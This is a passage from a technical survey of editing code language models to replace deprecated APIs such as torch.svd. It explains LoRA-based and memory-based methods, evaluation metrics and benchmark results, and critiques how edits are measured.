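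Even such small changes can add up. If 5,000 neurons are active with a coefficient of 1, and each of their weights moves by 0.0001 in the same direction, every number in the layer's output shifts by 0.5. The limit therefore reduces side effects but doesn't rule them out.

LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, restricts the form of the change instead of its size. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

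W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. After training, an editor can add BA to W₀ so that the edited model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting BA later undoes the edit.

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to adapt large models to new tasks cheaply, and a low rank does little to protect unrelated inputs. For an input x, the output changes by

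BAx = (a₁·x) b₁ + (a₂·x) b₂ + … + (a₈·x) b₈

where each a is a row of A and each b a column of B. This is like adding eight neurons with keys a and values b, but without an activation function to switch them off. In general, only inputs at right angles to all eight keys keep exactly the same output.

LoRA gives every matrix the same rank, although some matrices matter more than others for a given task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, distribute the ranks during training. They write the change as

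Δ = PΛQ

which has the same form as the singular value decomposition that torch.svd() computes. Λ contains one number for each pair of a column in P and a row in Q, and a penalty keeps the columns, and likewise the rows, close to perpendicular to each other. AdaLoRA regularly scores each pair by how sensitive the loss is to it, using the size of each weight times its gradient, and sets the numbers in Λ for the lowest-scoring pairs to zero. The vectors in P and Q remain, so a pair can return later if its score rises.

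Pairs from all the matrices compete for the same budget, so important matrices end up with higher ranks. But the score measures only how useful a pair is for the new answer, not how much it harms other code.

### Choosing which layers to train

Lin and colleagues found AdaLoRA the best of ten methods at making models use a new API, but it also changed the model's behaviour on much unrelated code. In their experiments it trained the attention weights in every layer. Their variant, AdaLoRA-L, trains only some layers, which it chooses as follows:

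1. For each piece of unfinished code, it computes the loss on the tokens of the up-to-date API, such as torch.linalg.svd, and ignores the rest of the line.
2. It computes the gradient g of this loss for each of the n editable weights in a layer, and scores the layer by the average squared gradient, S = (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n.
3. It averages each layer's scores over all the examples of an API.
4. It freezes the layers that score high for every API, on the assumption that they contain general knowledge.
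5. Among the remaining layers, it picks those with the highest scores for the target API and runs AdaLoRA on them alone.

If a layer had only two weights, with gradients of 0.3 and −0.1, its score would be (0.09 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.05. A high score means small changes to the layer would strongly affect the probability of the new API.

Lin and colleagues froze 8 of Qwen2.5-Coder's 36 layers as general and trained another 8 for each API, so the other 20 didn't change either. They also froze 8 and trained 8 of DeepSeek-Coder's 24 layers, and froze 4 and trained 4 of CodeGemma's 18. Scoring the layers is a one-off step that took 52, 117 and 189 seconds in the three models, or about 0.1 seconds per edit across the benchmark. The edits themselves took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.8 with AdaLoRA. The models still suggested their original API in 80% to 88% of unrelated cases, up from about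 half.

This improvement could simply come from training fewer layers. To test whether the choice of layers also matters, the group kept the number of trained layers fixed and varied how many general layers they froze, from 0 to 12. Freezing more of them raised specificity and hardly changed performance on the original examples or their rewordings, so the choice does matter. It also lowered portability, which suggests that an edit needs to change some of these general layers to carry over to different code. However, the frozen layers had high gradients for the new API, so perhaps any change there has larger effects, whatever the layers contain. Lin and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly chosen layers.

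The scores also come from all the examples of an API, including those later used as portability tests. The advantage is probably small, since the examples affect only the choice of layers. But a maintainer with just one example of a deprecated call would have less to base that choice on.

### Making a model less sensitive to the prompt

*Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CREME, a method that selects a layer for a different purpose, to stop small changes in a prompt from ruining the program. For example, when asked for 2ⁿ modulo p, CodeLlama correctly wrote pow(2, n, p). When two words in the prompt were misspelled as "mmodulo" and "numerixs", it incorrectly wrote (n * 2) % p.

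CREME starts from one prompt and an altered version of it. It tests each layer with a form of causal tracing, replacing all of the layer's vectors for the altered prompt with those from the original and checking how often the resulting program passes its tests. It then edits the layer where this recovers the most. If several layers tie, it takes the one where the two prompts' vectors differ most. Within that layer, it trains only the matrix of values in the feed-forward part, with the loss

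loss = ‖h_altered − h_original‖² + 0.1 · ‖h_new − h_original‖²

averaged over the tokens. The vectors h_original come from the original prompt before the edit, while h_altered and h_new come from the altered and original prompts as training proceeds. The first term makes the altered prompt look like the original to the layers above, and the second keeps the original prompt's vectors where they were. Training needs no reference program, though the search for the layer needs tests.

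The main experiment tested CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two benchmarks, with prompts altered either by removing prepositions or by deleting and mistyping letters. The group kept only prompts where the alteration had lowered the pass rate by at least 30 percentage points. They edited the model using one prompt and tested it on the others with the same kind of alteration. Averaged over the eight combinations of model, benchmark and alteration, the pass rate rose from 23% to 37%, compared with 69% for the original prompts. The paper describes this as a 63% improvement, but the edit recovered less than a third of the drop the alterations had caused.

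Across 20 kinds of alteration, CREME recovered about 30% of the loss on average. It recovered the least, 16%, when the whole sentence was reworded, so it helps more with typos than with the kind of rewording that GRACE failed on. Pass rates on the original benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point, so it did little harm elsewhere.

Searching for the right layer helped only modestly. Editing a random middle layer instead lowered the average recovery in the main experiment from 37% to 30%. One possible reason is that replacing all the vectors at any layer gives the layers above it the original prompt's information, so many layers may look about equally good in the search.

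### Reach and disturbance

A third approach trains a second network to predict the weight change. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) presents MALMEN, in which this network converts the fine-tuning gradients for each edit into a proposed change. A least-squares formula then combines the proposed changes for many edits into a single change.

A memory such as GRACE applies an edit only to inputs within an explicit radius of the edited example, and every other input keeps its old output. But the edit also misses any relevant code that the distance test fails to match, and A-GRACE's losses on CoNaLa-Edit show that a looser test can do harm. Training has no such test, so a change to the weights can affect code that looks quite unlike the example if the model processes the two in similar ways. The change reaches unrelated code in the same way,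 so training tends to spread an edit further and disturb more of the model's other behavior.

Keeping an edit separate from the model is also useful when several versions of a library are in use. A team could load a GRACE codebook, or a LoRA update that it hasn't merged into the weights, only for projects on a recent version of PyTorch. Projects on an older version could keep using the original model.

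## How is an edit measured?

An editor who replaces torch.svd() wants to know whether the model now writes torch.linalg.svd() where it should, and whether it otherwise behaves as before. Researchers split both questions into several tests, because a method can do well on one and badly on the next. For the svd_basis edit, the usual tests are:

| Question | Measure | Test input |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new call appear in the edited case? | Effectiveness | the unfinished svd_basis(points) |
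| Does it appear when the wording changes? | Generalization | the same function with other names |
| Does it appear in different code? | Portability | an unfinished principal component analysis |
| Does similar code stay the same? | Specificity | code that resembles svd_basis but needs neither call |
| Does the model still write varied text? | Fluency | a longer passage that it writes freely |
| Can it still program? | General coding test | a standard set of problems |

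### Did the target change?

The effectiveness test repeats the input used for the edit. It is informative only if the model got that input wrong before the edit. Lin and colleagues therefore ran each unedited model three times on every candidate prompt and kept only the prompts where the model produced the deprecated call all three times.

To test generalization, some benchmarks use much milder rewordings than others. Li and colleagues had another language model freely rewrite their English requests. They didn't trust a language model to rewrite Python functions without breaking them, so they only renamed the variables, using plausible names predicted by CodeBERT, a small model of code. Lin's group gave GPT-4.1 fourteen rewording rules and told it to apply as many as possible. For example, it changed `svd_basis(points)` to `svd_basis(data_points)` and `points-center` to `data_points-centroid`.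 If the unedited model no longer suggested the old function, GPT-4.1 tried again, up to ten times. Two researchers then checked that the meaning was unchanged.

To test portability, Lin's group randomly picked another real function for which the model had written the same deprecated call. For Qwen2.5-Coder, 8 of the 75 APIs had only one example, so they could not be tested this way.

Some papers use "generalization" differently. Chhetri and colleagues use it for new programming problems that need the same API, and Xue and colleagues for other programs that failed with the same kind of error. Both meanings are closer to portability, so generalization scores from different papers are not comparable.

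### Did anything else change?

Specificity is hardest to preserve on inputs that resemble the edited one. Researchers find these inputs with an embedding model, which turns each piece of code into a vector so that similar pieces lie close together. Lin's group searched 100,000 random Python files with CodeBERT and took the five nearest pieces that contained neither the old call nor the new one. Li's group took the five nearest neighbours from data they had set aside.

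In both benchmarks, whatever the unedited model wrote counts as correct, even if it was wrong, so an edit that happens to fix a neighbouring mistake loses points. Unedited models don't always score 100% themselves, which Lin and colleagues attribute to outputs varying between runs, even when the software always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek-Coder repeated its own API call in only 86.4% of cases, compared with 99.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder. A specificity of 84% would therefore be a small loss for DeepSeek-Coder but a large one for Qwen2.5-Coder.

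*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) points out that a fixed set of neighbours can't reveal changes outside it. Its benchmark compares the internal vectors of the edited and unedited models, which can detect more changes, although a changed vector need not lead to a different program. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) objects that standard tests lack negative examples, so an edit can succeed through a shortcut. A negative example for the svd_basis edit might be a NumPy program that needs numpy.linalg.svd(). A model that had learned to write torch.linalg.svd() after any centred matrix would fail that test.

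A broader check is to run the same general coding test before and after the edit. Liu and colleagues use HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and call the result SPass@k. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* does the same. This detects widespread damage but can miss damage close to the edit. After AdaLoRA-L edits, Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score was within 0.6 points of the original, but its specificity on Lin's neighbours had fallen from 99.3% to 88.1%.

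Fluency measures how varied the model's text is:

fluency = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

Here f(k) is the share of all n-grams (runs of n tokens) in the text that are the n-gram k. A text with four equally common pairs of tokens scores 2, and a text that only repeats one token scores 0. Li's group had the models write 64 tokens and reported scores of around 500 for the unedited models. These are presumably the formula's values times 100, since a 64-token text can't score above 6. A low score is good evidence that the model is stuck in a loop, but a high score is only weak evidence that it works normally, because random tokens also rarely repeat.

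Masking supplies no new answer to check for, so the tester compares the loss on code that uses the API with the loss on other code, as in the earlier NumPy experiment. Both measurements are needed to show that a mask is selective, because general damage could also cause a loss on the API code, and a mask that did nothing would also leave other code unharmed.

### Comparing the output with a reference

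All these tests need a rule for deciding whether an output is right. The cheapest rules compare it with a reference line:

- Exact match is 1 if the whole line agrees with the reference token by token, and 0 otherwise.
- API exact match is 1 if the line contains the new API, whatever else it contains.
- BLEU measures how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference.
- ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that both lines contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

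For an output of c tokens and a reference of r tokens, the usual formulas are

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

ROUGE-L = 2L / (r + c)

where pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that match, and L is the length of the longest shared sequence. The factor b penalises short outputs. It is e^(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose svd_basis must return the main directions of the points as rows, and x contains the centred points. The table compares five invented completions, with the reference at the top.

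| Completion | Exact match | API exact match | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return torch.linalg.svd(x, full_matrices=False)[2]` | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| `return torch.linalg.svd(x, full_matrices=False).Vh` | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | yes |
| `return torch.linalg.svd(x, full_matrices=False)[2].T` | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 | no |
| `return torch.svd(x)[2].T` | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.71 | yes, until PyTorch removes it |
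| `return torch.linalg.eigh(x.T @ x)[1].flip(1).T` | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.51 | yes |

The line ending in .Vh does the same thing as the reference, selecting the third factor by name instead of by position, but exact match rejects it. The line that adds .T to the reference returns columns instead of rows, yet it passes API exact match and gets higher scores than the correct .Vh version on both overlap metrics. The eigh line finds the same directions without a singular value decomposition, as long as there are at least as many points as dimensions and the tests ignore the sign of each direction.

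The deprecated call gets a ROUGE-L of 0.71 because it shares most of its tokens with the reference. Similarly, in Lin's benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder used the new API on just 2.7% of the editing prompts before any edit, but it scored 40.4 out of 100 in BLEU and 63.4 in ROUGE-L. So an edited model with a ROUGE-L of 60 may have learned nothing. Lin's group still checks single lines of text because running the code would require separate tests for each of more than 3,000 cases.

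Some evaluations also make the task easier through teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester feeds the model the prompt together with the correct answer, so the model predicts each token as if it had written all the previous ones correctly. If a model edited to write "torch.linalg.svd(" still predicts "svd" after "torch.", it gets that token wrong. The tester then supplies "linalg", and the model easily predicts the ".svd(" that follows. Most tokens count as correct, although the model would have written the old call on its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that scores fell for every method it tested once the models had to continue from their own tokens.

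### Running the program

Tests that run the code accept every correct solution, however it looks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs per problem, count how many pass, and compute

Pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k failing programs) / (number of ways to choose any k programs)

If two of five programs pass, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so Pass@2 is 0.7. Pass@1 is 0.4 and Pass@5 is 1. Compiles@k is calculated the same way but counts programs that compile. A high k overstates how useful the model is to a programmer who sees only one suggestion, since that programmer gets little from a solution that turns up once in five attempts.

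Pass@5 can also make an edit look worse than it is. On the main problem sets in Chhetri's study, every unedited model starts at exactly 1.00, which suggests that the group kept only problems the model had solved at least once in five attempts. Some of those successes were probably lucky. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has only a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five new attempts, with or without an edit. On unrelated problems, an A-GRACE edit left CodeLlama's Pass@1 unchanged at 0.71, but Pass@5 fell from 1.00 to 0.90. That drop may come largely from how the problems were chosen. A second run of the unedited model would show how much, but the paper doesn't report one.

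A program can pass the tests without using the new API, so passing doesn't prove that the edit worked. Chhetri and colleagues therefore divide successes into Adoption@k, for problems solved with the new API, and Workaround@k, for problems solved without it. In their tables, the two add up to Pass@k. For example, after an FT-L edit, CodeLlama's Pass@5 of 0.40 consisted of 0.17 adoption and 0.23 workaround.

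Some workarounds pass the tests but are slower programs. One edit changed math.sqrt() to return a tuple, a small list of values. The task was to add up a number's odd factors, and the original solution used the square root to end its search early. The edited model's program searched up to the number itself and still passed. In another case, the model replaced a fast test for prime numbers with trial division. The task allowed numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, for which trial division would take impossibly long, but the tests contained only small numbers.

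Searching a program for a function's name may not show whether the program uses an update to that function. For example, Liu and colleagues describe an invented update that adds a "reverse" argument to NumPy's sorting function argsort. A program could call argsort in the old way and then reverse the result in a separate step. Their measure, UPass@k, excludes such programs by running each one twice. The program must pass all tests with the updated function and fail at least one with the old function. For torch.linalg.svd(), the second run could use a copy of PyTorch without that function.

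UPass needs tests with fixed answers. A test that called the new function to compute the expected result would fail in the old environment whatever the program did, so a workaround would count as a success.

Another approach is to set problems that can be solved only by using the API. Chhetri's group found this hard even for os.getpid(), which returns a running program's ID number. They had to name the library in the prompt and check by hand that nothing else in it would solve the problem. This produced only five edits, with ten problems for testing generalization.

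### Dividing a loss between compiling and correctness

An edited model can fail because its programs don't compile or because they compile and give wrong results. Chhetri and colleagues separate the two with

P = C × Q

where P is Pass@k, C is Compiles@k, and Q is the rate of correct solutions once something compiles. On problems that need the edited API, FT-L lowered CodeLlama's C from 1.00 to 0.76 and its P from 1.00 to 0.63. Q therefore fell from 1.00 to 0.63 / 0.76, or about 0.83.

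The total loss is 0.37, but the share due to compilation depends on which change comes first. If C falls first, it costs 0.24, and the fall in Q costs another 0.13. If Q falls first, it costs 0.17, and the fall in C costs 0.20. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages over both orders:

loss from compilation = (1.00 − 0.76) × (1.00 + 0.83) / 2 ≈ 0.22

loss from correctness = (1.00 − 0.83) × (1.00 + 0.76) / 2 ≈ 0.15

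Compilation accounts for about 59% of the loss. The paper gives 61.28%, presumably because it started from unrounded rates.

Chhetri's group removed the old version of each API from the test environment, so a program with valid syntax may still count as failing to compile if it calls an outdated API. That would explain why FT-L's compile rate stayed at 1.00 on unrelated problems.

When nothing compiles, the split of the loss between the two causes is arbitrary. The paper's stated rule sets Q to 0 in that case, so the formulas assign half of the loss to each cause. The paper's tables instead assign all of it to compilation, as most people would.

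### A single score, and what an unedited model gets

KECode, the benchmark that Xue and colleagues built, combines several measures into one score. Its models translate 600 Java functions into D, and ten tests check each translation. The group sorts the programs that fail to compile by the similarity of their error messages, then makes edits aimed at the four most common kinds of error. Programs with one of these errors form the target group. The benchmark has five measures, all in percent:

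- Generalization is the share of the target group that the model translates correctly after the edit.
- Cluster drift is the size of the target group after the edit, divided by its size before.
- Locality is the share of the other programs that stay in the same category, such as "correct" or a particular kind of error.
- Destructiveness is the share of previously correct translations that are now wrong.
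- Reliability is the model's overall accuracy after the edit, divided by its accuracy before.

The printed formula for locality is looser, since a program passes if it just stays out of the target group. The results don't fit that formula. For TCPE with 16,384 units, the percentages imply that 82 outside programs failed the locality test, but the target group had only 65 members after the edit.

The overall score is

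score = (generalization − cluster drift) + (locality − destructiveness) + reliability

An unedited model corrects nothing, keeps its whole target group, changes nothing else and retains its accuracy, so it scores (0 − 100) + (100 − 0) + 100 = 100. Any method that scores below 100 did worse than no edit by this measure. TCPE with 16,384 units scored (32.86 − 46.43) + (82.17 − 6.86) + 109.71 = 171.45. MEMIT scored 14.96 and PMET −4.70. The printed score for ordinary fine-tuning is 86.40, but the formula gives 86.04. A-GRACE scored higher than these three, at 99.85, but corrected only 0.71% of the target group.

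The sum counts some changes several times. When an edit breaks a translation that was correct, reliability falls, destructiveness rises, and locality usually falls too. The score can also rank methods differently from plain accuracy. Putting a few examples in the prompt gave 61.33% correct translations and a score of 120.20, while LoRA gave 60.33% and a score of 147.27. LoRA scored higher mainly because it improved results more in the target group.

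Reporting separate numbers avoids this problem. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting whether a model learns an edit, whether it retains the edit and whether unrelated behaviour is preserved. In all 13 settings of their tests on short factual statements, ROME retained its edits but failed the requirement to preserve unrelated behaviour.

### Controls and a checklist

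High specificity means little without a successful edit, because a method that changes nothing has perfect specificity. For example, when Xue's group restricted TCPE's update to 16,237 inactive units, locality was 98.48% and destructiveness was 0.57%, but the edit corrected only 1.43% of the target group.

This experiment also controls for location, but only weakly, because changing inactive units can't affect the case being edited. A stricter control would make an equally large edit to randomly chosen active units, or to another layer. Such a control matters because patching random neurons also fixed every error on MENT's benchmark.

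A convincing test of the torch.svd() edit would meet these conditions:

1. The tester finds the neurons or layers with one set of projects and tests the edit on another.
2. The model writes complete programs from its own tokens, and the tester runs them both with and without torch.linalg.svd() available.
3. The tests cover the edited function, rewordings of it and different code that needs the same call.
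4. They also cover close neighbours, cases where the new call would be wrong, and a general coding test.
5. An unedited control goes through the same tests with newly generated programs.
6. A random-location control receives an edit of the same size and goes through the same tests.
7. The report gives each measure separately, both right after the edit and after later edits to other APIs.

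## How do the methods compare when outputs are checked against a reference answer?

Two studies have compared many of these methods on code models by checking the outputs against reference answers. Li and colleagues used six methods to correct generated code and code summaries, and Lin and colleagues used ten to replace deprecated calls. No method did well on every measure in either study, and ROME's results differed greatly between the two.

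### Correcting code and summaries

Li's benchmark, CLMEEval, consists of the two datasets from the earlier comparison of GRACE and A-GRACE. For CoNaLa-Edit, the group started with 594,000 pairs of English descriptions and Python snippets from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. DeepSeek-V2, a general language model, graded how well each description matched its snippet. The group kept the 170,487 pairs with the top grade, removed duplicates and randomly chose a sixth of the rest, 21,055 pairs, to use as edits. CodeSearchNet-Edit adds 16,020 Python functions from GitHub, each with a comment summarising it.

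The group edited CodeLlama and CodeQwen1.5, which have 7 billion parameters each, and StableCode, which has 3 billion. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for code generation with CodeLlama.

| Method | Effectiveness | Generalization (reworded requests) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.29 | 0.02 | 94.96 |
| FT-L | 4.79 | 0.53 | 68.58 |
| ROME | 48.23 | 37.84 | 0.03 |
| MEMIT | 8.21 | 11.73 | 0.00 |
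| PMET | 11.96 | 16.09 | 0.08 |
| MALMEN | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 93.67 | 0.03 | 92.89 |

GRACE's edits almost never reach the rewordings. ROME's edits reach many of them, but the edited model hardly ever gives exactly the same answer to an unrelated request as it did before the edit. ROUGE-L, which is more lenient than exact match, also shows this damage. Measured against the old answers to unrelated requests, it fell from 99.48 in the unedited model to 9.63 after a ROME edit.

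MEMIT and PMET scored higher on the reworded requests than on the requests used for the edits. This may be because the edits push the model towards the new line whatever the request, which would also explain why specificity is close to zero. The scores alone can't confirm this.

The ranking also changes from model to model. With the same settings, ROME's effectiveness was 41.93% in StableCode but only 3.42% in CodeQwen, while FT-L's was 4.79% in CodeLlama and 68.40% in CodeQwen. Only GRACE was above 80% in all three models. Li's group took the settings from earlier work on Llama 2, the general-purpose model from which Meta developed CodeLlama, so some of them may suit CodeQwen poorly.

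Every method was less effective at editing generated code than summaries, in all three models. In CodeLlama, ROME's effectiveness was 73.88% on summaries and 48.23% on code. Averaged over the models, effectiveness was 7% lower on code for GRACE, 48% lower for ROME and 90% lower for MALMEN. The code answers were shorter, averaging 30 tokens compared with 57 for the summaries, so length doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends on the task. The starting point probably matters too, because the unedited CodeLlama's summaries already had a ROUGE-L of 56 against the reference, compared with 10 for its code, so an edit to a summary had less to change.

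Lin and colleagues object that CLMEEval applies every edit without first checking whether the model was wrong. Skipping this check makes little difference for generated code, where the unedited models matched the reference in less than 0.3% of cases. It matters more for summaries, where CodeQwen was already right 11.54% of the time.

### Replacing deprecated calls

Lin's benchmark, EDAPIBench, is closer to the torch.svd() problem. Lin's group took Wang's 145 pairs of deprecated and new APIs and found 65,596 functions on GitHub that call one of the new APIs. They cut each function off just before the call to make a prompt, then kept the prompts that reliably led a model to write the deprecated API instead. This left 1,401 edits for Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters), 905 for CodeGemma (2 billion) and 1,072 for DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). Each model's edits cover 71 to 76 APIs.

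The next table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-Coder's lines that contained the right API. For specificity, the right API is the one the model used before the edit.

| Method | Effectiveness | Generalization (reworded code) | Portability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 85.2 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
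| A-GRACE | 96.2 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 97.8 |
| FT-L | 58.4 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 96.9 |
| LoRA | 24.0 | 17.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |

AdaLoRA-L avoided most of AdaLoRA's damage to unrelated code and did no worse on the other measures. A-GRACE did much less harm here than on CoNaLa-Edit.

The memory methods' results varied widely between models. In CodeGemma, GRACE had only 24.2% effectiveness and A-GRACE only 1.8% portability, while FT-L reached 89.0% effectiveness and 52.5% portability. Only AdaLoRA and AdaLoRA-L exceeded 98% effectiveness in all three models.

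Results also varied by library. AdaLoRA-L's specificity for PyTorch edits was 68.2% in DeepSeek-Coder and 75.3% in CodeGemma, compared with 91.3% and 88.6% for TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. These figures suggest that an edit to PyTorch's torch.svd() may do more harm than the averages indicate, though Lin and colleagues see no consistent pattern across libraries.

EDAPIBench hardly tests functions that a model has never seen. The libraries had deprecated all the old APIs before early 2024, when the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma ends. DeepSeek-Coder's data ends in February 2023, and the libraries deprecated six of the APIs used to test it after that. Portability was slightly lower for those six, but they account for only 38 edits.

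### Why ROME did so much better on CLMEEval

All four locate-then-edit methods (ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit) stayed below 10% effectiveness on EDAPIBench in all three models. In Qwen2.5-Coder, ROME edits lowered the ROUGE-L between the model's line and the reference from 63.4 to 17.5, so they changed the line a great deal without producing the new call. After PMET edits, ROUGE-L was still 56.3, which suggests that the model mostly kept writing its old line.

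Lin and colleagues' explanation, as mentioned earlier, is that code doesn't split into the subject, relation and object that these methods expect.

This can't be the whole reason, because the requests in CLMEEval don't split that way either, yet ROME got almost half of them exactly right in CodeLlama. Neither group tested the other's models, so the reasons for the difference can only be inferred.

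Scoring differences don't explain why ROME did better on CLMEEval than on EDAPIBench. CLMEEval is stricter because it requires the whole answer to match, while the EDAPIBench figures require only the right API. Prompt length is also an unlikely cause. CLMEEval's requests for code average only 15 tokens, but its functions to be summarised average 239, and ROME did even better on those.

The choice of model is a more likely factor. With the same benchmark and settings as in CodeLlama, ROME scored 3.42% in CodeQwen, which is close to its results on EDAPIBench. Both groups edited layer 5, following work on other models. Layer 5 is early in CodeLlama, which has 32 layers, but more than a quarter of the way through CodeGemma's 18. However, Lin's group reports that other layers and settings made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

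The selection of prompts may also have contributed. EDAPIBench uses only prompts for which the model reliably wrote the deprecated call before the edit, so the edit always has to overcome a strong preference. CLMEEval doesn't filter its prompts this way, and its models may often have had no strong preference to begin with.

### How much depends on the settings

Plain LoRA did surprisingly badly on EDAPIBench. In Qwen2.5-Coder, it produced the new API in 24.0% of edited cases, but none of the lines it generated fully matched the reference. It also preserved the original API in only 5.5% of unrelated cases. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to LoRA giving every matrix the same rank.

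A simpler explanation may be the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Lin's group trained both methods at a rate of 0.005. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, tried eight rates between 0.000001 and 0.001 on Llama 3.1 8B. For mathematical problems, LoRA did best at 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the rate Lin's group used. In tests on a smaller model, AdaLoRA and several other variants needed rates about 10 to 1,000 times higher than LoRA's to do equally well. He and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's extra penalty, which keeps its vectors close to perpendicular, slows its training.

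A learning rate of 0.005 may therefore have suited AdaLoRA but been too high for LoRA. The near-total loss of specificity fits this explanation, since overly large steps would damage the model's behaviour everywhere. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each method. When Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this for nine LoRA variants in *Learning Rate Matters*, each variant's best result was within 1% to 2% of plain LoRA's. AdaLoRA was not among the nine, and both studies trained on large datasets instead of single edits. LoRA might therefore still do worse than AdaLoRA on EDAPIBench with a tuned rate, but Lin's results don't establish that.

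The training procedure can matter just as much. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B. Editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next. When the group instead went through the whole set repeatedly, AdaLoRA's success rate rose from 3.8% to 90.5%.

The name FT-L refers to two different methods. In Yang's tests, FT-L trains only on the last token of an answer, and it scored 0% with either procedure. Li's group used the name for a version that trains on every token, which Yang and colleagues call FT-M. That version scored 75.3% with the usual procedure and 99.7% with the other.

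### What an edit costs, and in which models

A single edit takes seconds. Lin's group used consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory and measured these averages across their three models:

| Method | Time per edit | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| MALMEN | under 1 second | about 11.8 GB |
| AdaLoRA-L | 3.8 seconds | about 11.8 GB |
| AdaLoRA | 4.8 seconds | about 11.8 GB |
| ROME | 7.6 seconds | about 11.8 GB |
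| PMET | 21.2 seconds | 12.7 GB |

AlphaEdit needed the most memory, at 17.2 GB, and MEMIT the least, at 10.1 GB. MALMEN's speed is somewhat misleading because its second network needs 1,000 training steps before the first edit.

Larger models need GPUs with more memory. In tests by Li and colleagues, an edit to CodeLlama used around 30 GB, and MALMEN occasionally needed about 40 GB for CodeQwen. They conclude that a 48 GB GPU is typically enough for a 7-billion-parameter model.

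The six models in the two benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than 7 billion parameters. Lin's group also edited versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. AdaLoRA-L preserved unrelated behaviour better than AdaLoRA at every size, with no marked drop in its other scores. Yang and colleagues successfully edited models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they edited facts in general models, so the result may not apply to code.

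### Editing the model or correcting its output

The main alternative to editing is REPLACEAPI, Wang and colleagues' method, which repairs a deprecated call after the model has written it. Lin's group compared it with AdaLoRA-L. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-Coder's lines that contain the right API, then the percentage that match the reference completely.

| Test | Right API, REPLACEAPI | Right API, AdaLoRA-L | Whole line, REPLACEAPI | Whole line, AdaLoRA-L |
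|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 97.8 | 98.2 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Generalization | 84.4 | 90.8 | 17.9 | 42.4 |
| Portability | 97.2 | 74.3 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Specificity | 99.2 | 88.1 | 93.5 | 76.9 |

REPLACEAPI is much better at getting the new name into different code, and it leaves almost all unrelated code unchanged because it acts only when a deprecated name appears. It did slightly worse on the reworded prompts because some of them no longer led the model to write the deprecated call, so there was nothing to replace.

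AdaLoRA-L's clearest advantage is in matching whole lines on the edited inputs, at 63.9% against 22.8% for REPLACEAPI. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that editing teaches the model to use the new API with the right arguments, while REPLACEAPI mainly corrects the name. The portability results cast doubt on this interpretation. When the model had to use the same API in different code, AdaLoRA-L matched the whole line in 21.4% of cases and REPLACEAPI in 22.8%. REPLACEAPI also led in the other two models, by 22.7% to 17.1% in CodeGemma and 14.2% to 10.3% in DeepSeek-Coder, but the difference was statistically significant only in DeepSeek-Coder. Much of AdaLoRA-L's lead on the edited inputs therefore probably comes from training on those same lines.

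These figures don't measure the share of code that works, because a correct line can differ from the reference. But REPLACEAPI does have weaknesses with arguments and return values. It keeps everything the model wrote before the old name, so "U, S, V = torch.svd(" becomes "U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd(". The variable V then receives the transposed factor, and later code may use it incorrectly. The model can also add unwanted text to the new name as it continues the line. Wang and colleagues describe a case where REPLACEAPI inserted TensorFlow's tf.saved_model.load and CodeGen added "_meta_graph_def", which made the call invalid.

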